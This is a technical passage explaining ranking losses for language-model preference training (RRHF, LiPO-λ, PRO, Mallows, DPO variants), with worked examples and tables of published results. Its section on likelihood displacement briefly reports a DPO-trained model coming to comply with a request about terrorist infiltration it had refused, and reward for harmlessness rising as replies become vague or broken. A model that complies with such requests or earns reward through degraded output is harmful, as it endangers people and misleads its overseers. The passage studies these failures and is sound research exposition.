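Because log-probabilities are negative, dividing a close rival's score by a higher temperature has the side effect of moving it nearer to zero. B's score rises from −0.9 to −0.45, while A's rises only from −1.2 to −0.96. The total loss therefore increases from 1.57 to 1.85 even though every push is weaker. Song and colleagues found that the temperatures helped considerably when they trained with the ranking term alone, and somewhat when they included the SFT term.

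### LiPO-λ

LiPO-λ applies DPO's logistic loss to every pair in the list and gives each pair its own weight:

L = Σ Δᵢⱼ · log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/log₂(1 + placeᵢ) − 1/log₂(1 + placeⱼ)|

The sum is over pairs in which response i is better than response j, and s is DPO's score. The gain G is 2^ψ − 1, where ψ is the response's quality label, between 0 and 1. The place is the response's current position in the policy's ranking, which may be wrong.

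The weights come from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality that adds up the gains of all the results after discounting those further down the list. The gain in first place counts in full, the gain in second is multiplied by 0.63 and the gain in third by 0.5. With the rewards in the example as labels, the gains are 0.87 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.07 for C. The weight for each pair is the amount DCG would change if the two swapped places. Swapping A and B would turn the policy's order of B, A, C, which has a DCG of 0.90, into the correct order, which has 1.10, so their weight is 0.20. The weights are 0.10 for A and C and 0.12 for B and C, and the total loss is 0.28.

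Liu, Qin and colleagues call this loss listwise, although it is a sum over pairs, because each pair's weight depends on where the policy currently ranks the two responses among all the others. The weights also depend on the size of the rewards. If B's reward were 0.89 instead of 0.4, swapping A and B would barely affect DCG, and that pair's weight would fall to 0.005. The loss would then push hardest on B and C, which the policy already ranks correctly, while RRHF would still push only on A and B.

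Both parts of the weight, the difference in gain and the difference in discount, seem to matter. When Liu, Qin and colleagues replaced either one with a constant, the trained models did worse on both tasks they tested. If both are constant, the loss is the DPO loss summed over all pairs.

Reward-weighted lists have since spread to image generation. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on all the candidate images for a prompt at once, weighting each image by how much its reward differed from the rest of the group's.

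### Where each loss pushes

The table applies every loss to the same three scores to show how the penalties differ. In practice, SLiC-HF, DPO and LiPO-λ would calculate different scores for these responses, so the table compares the shapes of the penalties, not the complete methods. The push is how strongly each loss moves the two scores in a pair apart.

| Loss | Total loss | Push on A over B | Push on A over C | Push on B over C |
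|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge without a margin (RRHF) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge with a margin of 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic, all pairs | 1.85 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.57 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Lambda-weighted logistic | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The totals are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A and B are the only pair out of order. All of RRHF's push is on this pair, compared with 57% for the lambda-weighted loss and 42% each for the logistic and Plackett-Luce losses.

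The hinge with a margin of 1 pushes equally on all three pairs, because none of them has a gap as large as 1. The two pushes on B cancel out, so training raises A and lowers C but doesn't move B, the misranked response. A margin of 1 is modest for total log-probabilities, but RRHF uses averages, for which it requires a typical token in the better response to be 2.7 times as probable as one in the worse response. A margin added to RRHF would need to be much smaller.

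### LiPO's comparison

Liu, Qin and colleagues compared these losses using the same responses, labels and type of score for each. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on each of two tasks, Reddit summarization and the helpful part of HH. The SFT model generated eight responses per prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter pairwise ranker labeled them.

PaLM 2, a Google language model, evaluated each trained model's responses by comparing them with the reference summaries in the Reddit dataset and the chosen replies in the HH dataset.

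| Loss | AI-judged win rate, Reddit | AI-judged win rate, HH |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Hinge with a margin | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO on all pairs) | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Lambda-weighted logistic (LiPO-λ) | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The softmax loss trains the policy to match each response's share of the total label. Liu, Qin and colleagues note that it suits lists where few items have a positive label, such as clicks on search results. By contrast, eight plausible responses from one model all have substantial labels.

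On Reddit, the other four losses were within about a point of each other, which is also about the margin of error on each. On HH, LiPO-λ led the pairwise logistic loss by 3.1 points, too much to attribute to sampling error. The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than the pairwise logistic loss on either task, so considering the whole list doesn't help in itself. Liu, Qin and colleagues attribute the weak result to the fact that the Plackett-Luce loss enforces a complete order regardless of the labels.

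The pairwise ranker gave all four losses much higher win rates on HH than PaLM 2 did, from 90% to 93%. But Liu, Qin and colleagues had trained the policies on the ranker's judgments and also used it to choose which checkpoints to keep, so the PaLM 2 results are better evidence.

Human raters compared three of the models and either chose the best response or expressed no preference.

| Task and policy size | Pairwise logistic | Plackett-Luce | LiPO-λ |
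|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 770 million parameters | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| HH, 770 million parameters | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Reddit, 11 billion parameters | 25% | 19% | 27% |

They also rated every response from 1 to 5, and these ratings were closer. On HH, LiPO-λ averaged 3.72 and the others each averaged 3.66.

LiPO-λ's advantage shrank with the larger policy. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the 11-billion-parameter model trained with LiPO-λ won 69.8% of comparisons on HH, compared with 68.8% for each of the other two losses. Its lead over the pairwise logistic loss fell from 3.1 points to 1.0, which is about the margin of error. The larger model raised every win rate by more than 20 points on HH and by about 15 on Reddit.

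None of these rows tests RRHF itself. The hinge in this comparison ranks log-ratios to a reference model, has a margin of 1 and has no SFT term. Since β was 0.05, the better response's log-ratio had to exceed the worse response's by 20 to satisfy the margin. The Plackett-Luce row omits PRO's length normalization, temperatures and SFT term. The experiment isolates the effect of the penalty's shape, but does not measure how much RRHF gains or loses from its different score and SFT term.

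### Permutative preference alignment

LiPO-λ uses DCG only to weight pairs. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train the policy on a version of DCG itself. They divide it by the highest value any order of the list could reach, which gives normalized DCG (NDCG). In the example, NDCG is 0.90/1.10, or 0.82, and a perfect order scores 1.

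They object that a low pairwise loss doesn't guarantee a correct order. With two responses, a logistic loss below log 2 (0.69) means the better one is ranked higher. With more than two, the average over all pairs can be below log 2 even when some pairs are in the wrong order. In the example, the three logistic penalties average 0.62, but B is still ranked above A.

NDCG can't be used directly as a loss, because it changes only when two responses swap ranks. If A's score rose gradually from −1.2, NDCG would stay at 0.82 until A overtook B at −0.9, then jump to 1. Everywhere else the gradient is zero, so gradient descent would not update the model.

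Zhao, Wang and Yin solve this by replacing the sorting step with an approximation that gives every response a share of every place. In the example, B would get 52% of first place, A 32% and C 16%. A small rise in A's score increases its share of first place and therefore the approximate NDCG. A further adjustment makes each response's shares add up to 100%. Without this adjustment, the trained model's win rate over its starting model fell from 64.3% to 57.3%.

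A temperature setting controls how closely the approximation follows the exact measure. Closer approximations produced worse models. Zhao, Wang and Yin suggest this happened because many of the responses were similar in quality, and the exact measure forces a strict order on them.

They trained three models on lists of eight responses, ranked by a reward model. The table gives each model's win rate over its starting model, as judged by a separate preference model. The Mistral results come from an earlier version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024).

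| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, best and worst response only | 60.8% | 71.9% | – |
| Logistic, all pairs | 63.8% | 85.3% | 73.0% |
| Hinge with a margin | 63.3% | 84.1% | 72.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 63.0% | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Lambda-weighted logistic | 62.3% | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| Permutative preference alignment | 64.3% | 85.0% | 74.3% |

The differences between the whole-list losses are small and inconsistent. Permutative preference alignment led on two models and came third on Mistral. The lambda-weighted loss, which had done best in Liu, Qin and colleagues' comparison, did worse than the other whole-list losses in the table on two of the three models. The hinge loss, again with a reference model, stayed within about two points of the best result on every model. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 questions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, permutative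 preference alignment came first with all three models, but always by less than one point, which is about eight questions.

The number of responses mattered more than the choice of loss. On Mistral, using all eight responses instead of only the best and worst raised the win rate of the logistic loss by 13 points. Comparing the best response with each of the other seven worked about as well as comparing all 28 pairs. Similarly, removing the comparisons among lower-ranked responses from PRO had reduced its performance only slightly.

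Human raters preferred permutative preference alignment to the starting model in 68% of comparisons, to DPO in 55% and to LiPO-λ in 54%. The study had 300 comparisons in total, or roughly 100 per baseline, so the last two results could easily be due to chance.

### Ranked choice modeling

A person who reads five responses may be confident about the best one or two but unsure how to order the rest. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) builds losses for this kind of feedback from choice models, which researchers in economics and marketing have long used to predict which product a customer will pick. Here the prompt corresponds to the shopping situation and the candidate responses to the products. The choice model uses DPO's log-ratios as scores to calculate the probability of the choice the person actually made, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

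This procedure produces the DPO loss when it is applied to two responses with the Bradley-Terry formula. With longer lists and the multinomial logit model, the standard choice model in economics, it produces the Plackett-Luce loss, except that the series of picks can stop after the top few responses.

Tang and Feng's other example is a version of the Mallows model, which uses only the order of the responses. It assumes that each prompt has a true ranking and that people depart from it at a rate set by φ, a number between 0 and 1. Given two responses, a person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + φ), however different they are. If φ is 0.25, that probability is 80%. When somebody picks response w as the best in a set, the loss is:

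−log φ(x) · Σ σ(sᵢ − s_w)

The sum covers the other responses in the set. In the exact version of the model, it counts how many of them the policy ranks above the chosen one. The logistic function smooths that count to give it a gradient. The factor −log φ(x) gives more weight to prompts on which people are likely to agree. Tang and Feng estimate this factor using a measure of uncertainty.

Unlike the other losses, the Mallows loss does little to correct serious errors. The magnitude of its gradient on a pair peaks at 0.25, when the two scores are equal, and shrinks as they move apart in either direction. If the policy scores the worse response 5 points above the better one, the magnitude is 0.99 for the ordinary logistic loss and 0.007 for the Mallows loss. Such a pair may be mislabeled, in which case ignoring it is sensible, but if the label is correct, a confident error goes almost uncorrected.

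Tang and Feng sampled responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ranked them with a reward model and trained the same model on the ranked responses. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the trained model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2. Judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also includes a win rate adjusted for length.

| Loss | Feedback for each prompt | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
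|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| SimPO | One pair | 38.8% | 44.2% |
| DPO, all implied pairs | Top two of five | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Multinomial logit | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows | One pair | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% |

The best Mallows version beat DPO by 12.8 points on the ordinary win rate but by only 0.7 after adjustment for length, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. SimPO did better than both on the adjusted measure. Most of the 12.8-point gain did not require richer feedback, since the Mallows loss was already 8.5 points ahead of DPO when both used one pair per prompt. Results on two other models were mixed. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the top-two Mallows loss had the best adjusted win rate, at 29.6% to SimPO's 26.3%, but with Gemma-2-9B it trailed DPO,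 at 55.6% to 58.0%.

The rows for DPO on all implied pairs and for multinomial logit use the same top-two rankings. Splitting the rankings into pairs did much worse here than keeping them whole, but Liu, Qin and colleagues found the two approaches about equal. These studies used different models, data and judges, so neither approach is clearly better in general.

Tang and Feng also list results for RRHF, but they are hard to trust. The AlpacaEval 2 figures for RRHF and SLiC-HF, including the standard errors, are identical to two decimal places, although the two methods use different losses. At least one of the two rows is probably a mistake.

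Using more of the ranking brought no further benefit. With five responses per prompt, the Mallows loss had a win rate of 53.0% using the top two, 52.6% using the top three and 51.1% using the top four, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and so adds noise. Training took 2.3 hours with two responses per prompt and 3.5 hours with five, however many of the five were ranked.

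## How ranking losses can damage the model, and what prevents it

A ranking loss depends on the difference between two scores. Training can therefore lower it by making both responses less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. Suppose DPO's reference model gives a preferred response A a log-probability of −120 and a worse response B −118. With β at 0.1, two very different results of training have the same loss:

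| Policy | log P(A) | log P(B) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −118 | 0.69 |
| A rises and B falls | −115 | −130 | 0.17 |
| Both fall | −125 | −140 | 0.17 |

In the second row A has become 148 times as likely as before, and in the third it is 148 times less likely.

A fall in A's probability does not always hurt users, since nobody needs the model to write A word for word. It can hurt them if bad responses become more likely as a result. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so whatever probability A and B lose goes to other responses, and the ranking loss does not depend on which ones.

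Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives an example from earlier work by Razin and colleagues. Gemma-2B-it, a small Google chat model, at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but DPO training could make it comply because probability moved away from refusals in general. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern, the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on outputs the model already strongly favored.

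### Responses outside the list

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reduced the problem to three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third, U. The training data contains one comparison, in which A beats B. DPO's loss is then:

log(1 + (P(B)/P(A))^β)

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever P(B) is zero and P(A) is not. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and U 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes A. The first policy can't be the exact solution to PPO's objective, because that solution only rescales the reference probabilities, which leaves U's at zero.

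The table applies RRHF's loss to the same example, treating each response as a single token.

| P(A), P(B), P(U) | DPO loss | RRHF ranking term | RRHF SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RRHF's hinge loss does not exclude the bad policies, because it is zero in every row, including the second, where U has 90% of the probability and A is no more likely than B. The SFT term excludes them because it is zero only for a policy that always writes A.

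The SFT term steers training away from this damage but doesn't guarantee protection, because in practice training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum.

The counterexample is artificial too, since a real language model gives every response some probability. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible responses each, using comparisons that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though no comparison included it. The reward model made similar errors about unseen responses, but PPO still learned the best policy. PPO samples from the policy during training, so its KL penalty applies to any responses the policy starts to generate, while DPO's loss covers only the responses in the dataset.

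### Gradient entanglement

The examples so far show that a loss *permits* both probabilities to fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when a training step actually makes this happen. Both responses come from the same network, so a change to the weights that lowers one usually affects the other. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let c⁺ and c⁻ be the strengths with which the loss pushes the better response up and the worse one down. For a small step of size η:

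Δ log P(y⁺ | x) ≈ η · (c⁺ · ‖g⁺‖² − c⁻ · ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

Δ log P(y⁻ | x) ≈ η · (c⁺ · ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − c⁻ · ‖g⁻‖²)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient, and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the inner product of the gradients g⁺ and g⁻, which is large and positive when they point in similar directions. If the inner product were zero, changing the likelihood of one response would not affect the other. When it is positive, lowering the likelihood of the worse response also lowers that of the better one, and raising the likelihood of the better response also raises that of the worse one.

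Suppose the gradient for the better response has length 2, the gradient for the worse has length 3, and their inner product is 4.8. DPO gives both gradients equal weight, so with c⁺ and c⁻ set to 1, the log-probability of the better response changes by 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 and that of the worse by 4.8 − 9 = −4.2, in units of η. The gap widens by 3.4, as intended, but both responses become less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often observed both responses becoming less likely as the gap widened, with a larger gradient for the worse response.

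For the better response to rise and the worse one to fall, the ratio of the two pushes must lie between two limits:

⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ / ‖g⁺‖² < c⁺/c⁻ < ‖g⁻‖² / ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

In the example the limits are 1.2 and 1.875. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this interval the disentanglement band. It narrows as the gradients align and vanishes when they point in exactly the same direction.

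An SFT term raises c⁺ and leaves c⁻ alone. For a pair that is out of order, or still within SLiC-HF's margin, the ratios are:

- SLiC-HF: c⁺/c⁻ = 1 + w, where w is the weight of the SFT term.
- RRHF: c⁺/c⁻ = n⁻/n⁺ + λ · n⁻, where λ is the weight of an SFT term summed over tokens, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the two responses.

RRHF's ratio depends on length because its ranking term compares per-token averages. Chen and colleagues leave out this division by length, so their analysis doesn't show how much the ratio depends on whether an implementation sums or averages the SFT loss. The table uses the gradients from the example, with both responses 100 tokens long.

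| Loss | c⁺/c⁻ | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Falls | Falls faster |
| SLiC-HF, w = 0.5 | 1.5 | Rises | Falls |
| RRHF, averaged SFT term | 2 | Rises | Rises more slowly |
| RRHF, summed SFT term | 101 | Rises | Rises faster |

RRHF easily meets the condition for the better response's probability to rise, but it can fail to meet the condition for the worse one's to fall. With a summed SFT term, the ranking term in this example is too weak even to rank the pair correctly. Once a pair is ranked correctly, c⁻ is zero, and the SFT term raises the probability of both responses if their gradients are aligned. This is harmless if the worse response is just dull. But if it contains instructions for a crime, developers want its probability to fall, and a correct ranking does not ensure that.

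Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested these predictions by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the Reddit summarization comparisons. The log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall with DPO, and both averages fell with SimPO. The better response's log-probability consistently rose with RRHF, SLiC-HF and other losses that explicitly support that response.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also traced the alignment of the gradients to wording shared by the better and worse responses. They trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the better response and the opposite label as the worse one. When each answer was a single word, the correct answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct answer became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. The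 gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, but those for the shared words were closely aligned. However, the measured gradients still satisfied the formal conditions in the cases where the correct answer became less likely. The researchers suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose, so the conditions are more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting it exactly.

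The choice of candidates matters because the near-identical drafts from plain beam search are the most likely to rise and fall in probability together.

Chen and colleagues used the analysis to design a remedy that rescales the two pushes during training to keep their ratio near the middle of the band. They didn't train a model with RRHF, but they tested CPO, which also has an SFT term. With CPO, the ratio often overshot the band, so both responses became more likely, as predicted for RRHF in the table.

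With Mistral-7B, rebalancing raised DPO's average on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 but moved CPO's only from 35.9 to 36.3 and left SimPO's at 36.4. An evaluation error may explain part of the large DPO gain. Without rebalancing, the DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, about what guessing would score, yet it solved as many GSM8K problems as the undamaged models. Its scores on three benchmarks also match, to two decimal places, those of another failed model that solved no GSM8K problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, rebalancing improved DPO by only half a point.

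### Damage to mathematical reasoning

The strongest evidence that RRHF can harm a model comes from Wang, Li and colleagues, who developed alignment fine-tuning (AFT). Basic AFT samples solutions from a fine-tuned model, sorts them by whether they reach the right answer, and trains the model to score the correct ones higher. To compare AFT with RRHF and PRO, which use longer rankings, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 1,000 GSM8K questions and had ChatGPT rate every solution against a reference answer, deducting a point for each wrong step. They then added each ranking term to the SFT loss.

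For LLaMA-7B, SFT alone solved 20.8% of the test problems. With RRHF's ranking term, the figure fell to 7.5%. The same thing happened with three other LLaMA models, and RRHF's average over all four was 10.0%, against 24.8% for SFT. RRHF's developers had already rejected ranking weights of 10 and 100, but here even small weights did damage:

| Weight on RRHF's ranking term | Problems solved |
|---|---|
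| 0 (SFT only) | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% |
| 1 | 7.5% |

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the way RRHF lowers the probability of worse responses. All eight solutions come from a competent model, so even a wrong one may contain mostly sound steps. Whenever a worse solution outscores a better one, RRHF lowers the probability of the whole worse solution at full strength, including the correct arithmetic and ordinary wording that both share. Ranking eight solutions together may have made this worse, since seven comparisons can lower the lowest-ranked solution in a single training step.

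The ranking term improved LLaMA-7B's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as intended, but the model became much worse at writing solutions. After RRHF training, it gave the correct solution a higher score in 87% of comparisons, up from 69% after SFT.

Falling probability explains only part of the damage. The perplexity of correct solutions rose from 1.60 to 1.80 with RRHF and to 2.34 with PRO, but the PRO model solved 18.7% of the problems, far more than the RRHF model. One possible reason is that perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token when the earlier ones are correct. When the model writes its own solution, it continues from what it has already written, and one strange token can make the rest go wrong. In one example from a model trained with AFT but without its safeguard, the solution broke down into a few numbers and symbols repeated over and over.

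### Stopping or limiting the push on worse responses

Wang, Li and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to stop the gradient on the worse response's score. The loss keeps the same value, but training treats that score as a fixed number, so it can reduce the penalty only by raising the better response's score. Suppose response A should outrank response B, but A scores −1.2 and B scores −0.9. Ordinary RRHF raises A's score and lowers B's, while this version only raises A's.

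The other remedy is a floor for the worse response's score:

floor = lowest score among the better responses − β

AFT's ranking term pushes the worse score s⁻ down in proportion to e^(s⁻ − s⁺), where s⁺ is the better score. An added constraint pushes s⁻ up in proportion to e^(T − s⁻), where T = 2 · floor − s⁺ and the floor is β below the lowest better score. The two pushes are equal at the floor, so s⁻ moves toward it from either side. For LLaMA-7B on these rankings, β was 0.05, so the method aims to keep the worse response only slightly below the better ones. If the lowest better response scores −1.20, the floor is −1.25, and a typical token of a worse response at the floor is about 95% as probable as one in that better response.

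The constrained versions of RRHF and PRO in the table use the stopped gradient, and AFT uses the floor.

| Ranking term added to SFT | Solved without constraint | Solved with constraint | Perplexity of correct solutions with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 7.5% | 25.5% | 1.35 |
| PRO | 18.7% | 25.8% | 1.45 |
| AFT | 7.0% | 26.1% | 1.37 |

All three now beat SFT, and they differ by no more than the variation between runs. The constraint mattered far more than the shape of the loss. It also had to cover every worse response. When Wang, Li and colleagues stopped the gradient only for the lowest-ranked solutions, AFT solved just 12.6% of the problems.

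These results support ranking less than they appear to. With the gradient stopped, RRHF's ranking term amounts to extra SFT on any response the model scores below a worse one. SFT on the best sampled solutions, with no ranking term, solved 25.1%. The results with right-or-wrong labels are similar. On the full GSM8K training set, LLaMA-7B solved 36.5% after SFT on the reference solutions, 39.8% after SFT that also included correct samples, and 40.4% and 40.3% with AFT's two constraints. Most of the gain came from training on more good solutions, and comparing them with bad ones added less than a percentage point.

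A probability floor is also questionable for harmful content. It preserves the sound steps in a flawed solution by keeping that solution reasonably probable, but it would also keep a dangerous reply nearly as likely as a safe one. Stopping the gradient has a milder form of this drawback, because nothing then directly lowers the dangerous reply's probability.

### When reward rises as the text gets worse

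Song and colleagues removed PRO's safeguards one at a time and measured the results on HH. They estimated text quality with BLEU, which scores the word sequences a response shares with a reference, and human preference with a separate reward model. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B trained on the original pairs. The last column covers helpfulness prompts from the dataset's online subset.

| Version of PRO | BLEU | Reward, all prompts | Reward, harmlessness | Reward, helpfulness (online) |
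|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21.5 | 55.4 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| No temperatures | 21.4 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| No SFT term | 9.9 | 53.3 | 67.2 | 49.3 |
| Neither | 5.1 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 42.8 |

Without the SFT term, BLEU fell by more than half, but the reward for harmlessness rose by four points. The term, which trains the model towards the better reply, had this large an effect even though its weight was only 0.05 in this setup.

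The two measures can diverge because the best way to earn a high reward for harmlessness is often to avoid saying something bad, and a vague or broken reply contains no dangerous instructions. Helpfulness requires actual content, so the same damage lowers the reward. In an extreme case, Song and colleagues added a ChatGPT response to each pair and removed both safeguards. BLEU on the harmlessness prompts was 5.9, yet the reward was still 69.6, only a little below the complete method's 73.1. Rewards on the three helpfulness subsets fell from about 65–67 to 32–34.

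A good answer can get a low BLEU score because it uses different words from the reference answer. Low scores are especially weak evidence of damage on the harmlessness prompts, where the chosen replies are often poor examples to copy. The drop in BLEU from 28.8 to 11.2 on the online helpfulness prompts is better evidence, because the reward also fell.

The SFT term mattered less when the list contained a stronger response. With ChatGPT's responses added, removing the term lowered BLEU only from 23.1 to 21.8 and barely changed the reward. But removing the temperatures as well cut the reward from 68.0 to 43.2. The temperatures weaken the push between responses with similar rewards, so either safeguard could partly make up for the loss of the other. Wang, Li and colleagues found the same on mathematics. Removing the temperatures from PRO lowered its success rate from 18.7% to 7.2%, but when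 they also stopped the gradient on worse responses, the difference was less than half a point.

### Comparing the safeguards

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, put several of these safeguards into one loss and removed each in turn. SLIME resembles RRHF with additions. It compares length-normalized log-probabilities with a hinge, includes an SFT term, and has no reference model. It also adds:

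- a hard margin, like SLiC-HF's
- a soft margin, which weakens the push as the gap grows
- a floor for each token of the worse response, with a penalty that grows quickly once the token's probability drops below about 0.29

Gemma3-4B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In MT-Bench, an AI judge grades conversations out of 10. Arena-Hard compares the model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a baseline model.

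| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| SimPO | 5.03 | 0.7 |
| DPO | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| SLIME without the SFT term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| SLIME without the floor | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| SLIME without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| SLIME without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Removing the SFT term did the most harm on both tests, and the hard margin mattered least. The Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about one point, so the order of the other components is uncertain. SimPO, which has neither an SFT term nor a reference model, failed almost completely on Arena-Hard. Poor tuning may be part of the reason, since Afanasyev and Iov set SimPO's margin at 0.2, well below the range its developers recommend. SLIME's advantage varied by model. On Llama3.2-3B it beat DPO on MT-Bench but trailed it on Arena-Hard, 9.7 to 11.1. No model in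 the study had more than 4 billion parameters.

A hinge that switches off once a pair is in the right order is a weaker safeguard than an SFT term. It stops the loss from needlessly pushing such pairs further apart, which helped in Hiss and colleagues' experiments. But RRHF had both a hinge and an SFT term when it damaged LLaMA's mathematical ability. SLIME may differ in the balance between its ranking and SFT terms, because it trains on a single pair per prompt and limits how far the worse response's probability can fall.

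A reference model offers less protection than its role in DPO suggests. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero despite its reference model. DPO subtracts one response's log-ratio from the other's, so a fall shared by both cancels out. The reference model did seem to protect against wrong rankings in Hiss and colleagues' test with random rankings, but that is a different problem from a shared fall.

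Some newer losses directly limit the drop in probability of both responses. DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant of DPO, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that aims to conserve the total probability of the two responses, so that probability lost by the worse response should go to the better one rather than to responses outside the pair.

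Developers can also change the data. Razin and colleagues found that discarding the pairs of responses with the most similar internal representations in the model could reduce displacement more than adding an SFT term. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping these pairs. Its method, MixDPO, uses the difficult pairs for SFT and the clearer ones for DPO, and on LLaMA-3-8B it did better than adding an SFT term to DPO for every pair. RRHF could do the same by training only on the better response when two candidates have nearly equal rewards. This would spare the slightly worse response, which the hinge loss now pushes down at full strength.

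## Whether the trained model ranks responses correctly

RRHF trains a policy to give better responses higher scores, so the policy should also be able to rank responses it did not write. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it works as both a language model and a reward model. If so, a developer could use one network to write several drafts and pick the best. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher score, and random guessing gets 50%.

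### RRHF as a reward model

Yuan and colleagues tested five models on HH pairs held out from training.

| Model | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model that ranked RRHF's candidates | 68.49% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca | 45.13% |
| LLaMA | 45.09% |

RRHF raised Alpaca's accuracy at ranking responses by almost 17 points, while PPO raised it by less than one. Yet the two trained policies' own responses had the same average reward, −1.03. A policy can therefore learn to write responses that a reward model scores highly without learning to rank responses it didn't write.

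The RRHF policy was about 7 points less accurate than the reward model. It had learned from that model's scores, including the mistaken ones, and it reproduced them imperfectly. If the policy was as likely to disagree with the reward model on pairs the reward model got right as on pairs it got wrong, the two agreed on about 82% of pairs. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so the policy's 61.75% accuracy is not far from what a careful person might get.

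A developer who already has the reward model gains little from a less accurate copy. The claim would matter more if people had ranked the candidates directly, because RRHF would then produce a scorer without a separate reward model. Yuan and colleagues suggested this use but did not test it.

### Why the other models fall below chance

An accuracy of 45% means that the untuned models tended to prefer the rejected reply. Reversing Alpaca's choices would raise its accuracy to 55%, so something about the replies consistently misled it. Yuan and colleagues noted this result but did not explain it.

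Length is the most likely cause, because people usually prefer the longer of two replies, and a longer reply tends to have a lower total log-probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured the ranking accuracy of 14 open models with both total and average log-probability.

| Test pairs | Accuracy with totals | Accuracy with averages |
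|---|---|---|
| HH, helpfulness | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| AlpacaFarm | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit comments) | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |

The choice of model hardly affected the totals on HH. GPT-2, from 2019, got 46.0% and Llama 2 7B Chat got 46.2%, which suggests that the figure mostly reflects reply length.

The RRHF paper's figures of 45% to 46% resemble the totals, although Yuan and colleagues describe their score as an average. They may have used totals here, or their selection of pairs or prompt format may have differed. Averaging is a less likely explanation for the figures because the chosen replies had a perplexity of 21 under a version of GPT-2, compared with 121 for the rejected replies. The chosen replies were therefore easier to predict per token, though a few very strange replies could have raised the second figure. If the test did use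 totals, RRHF's 61.75% is more impressive, because its ranking term compares averages and does not offset the penalty that totals impose on long replies.

### Ranking summaries and solutions

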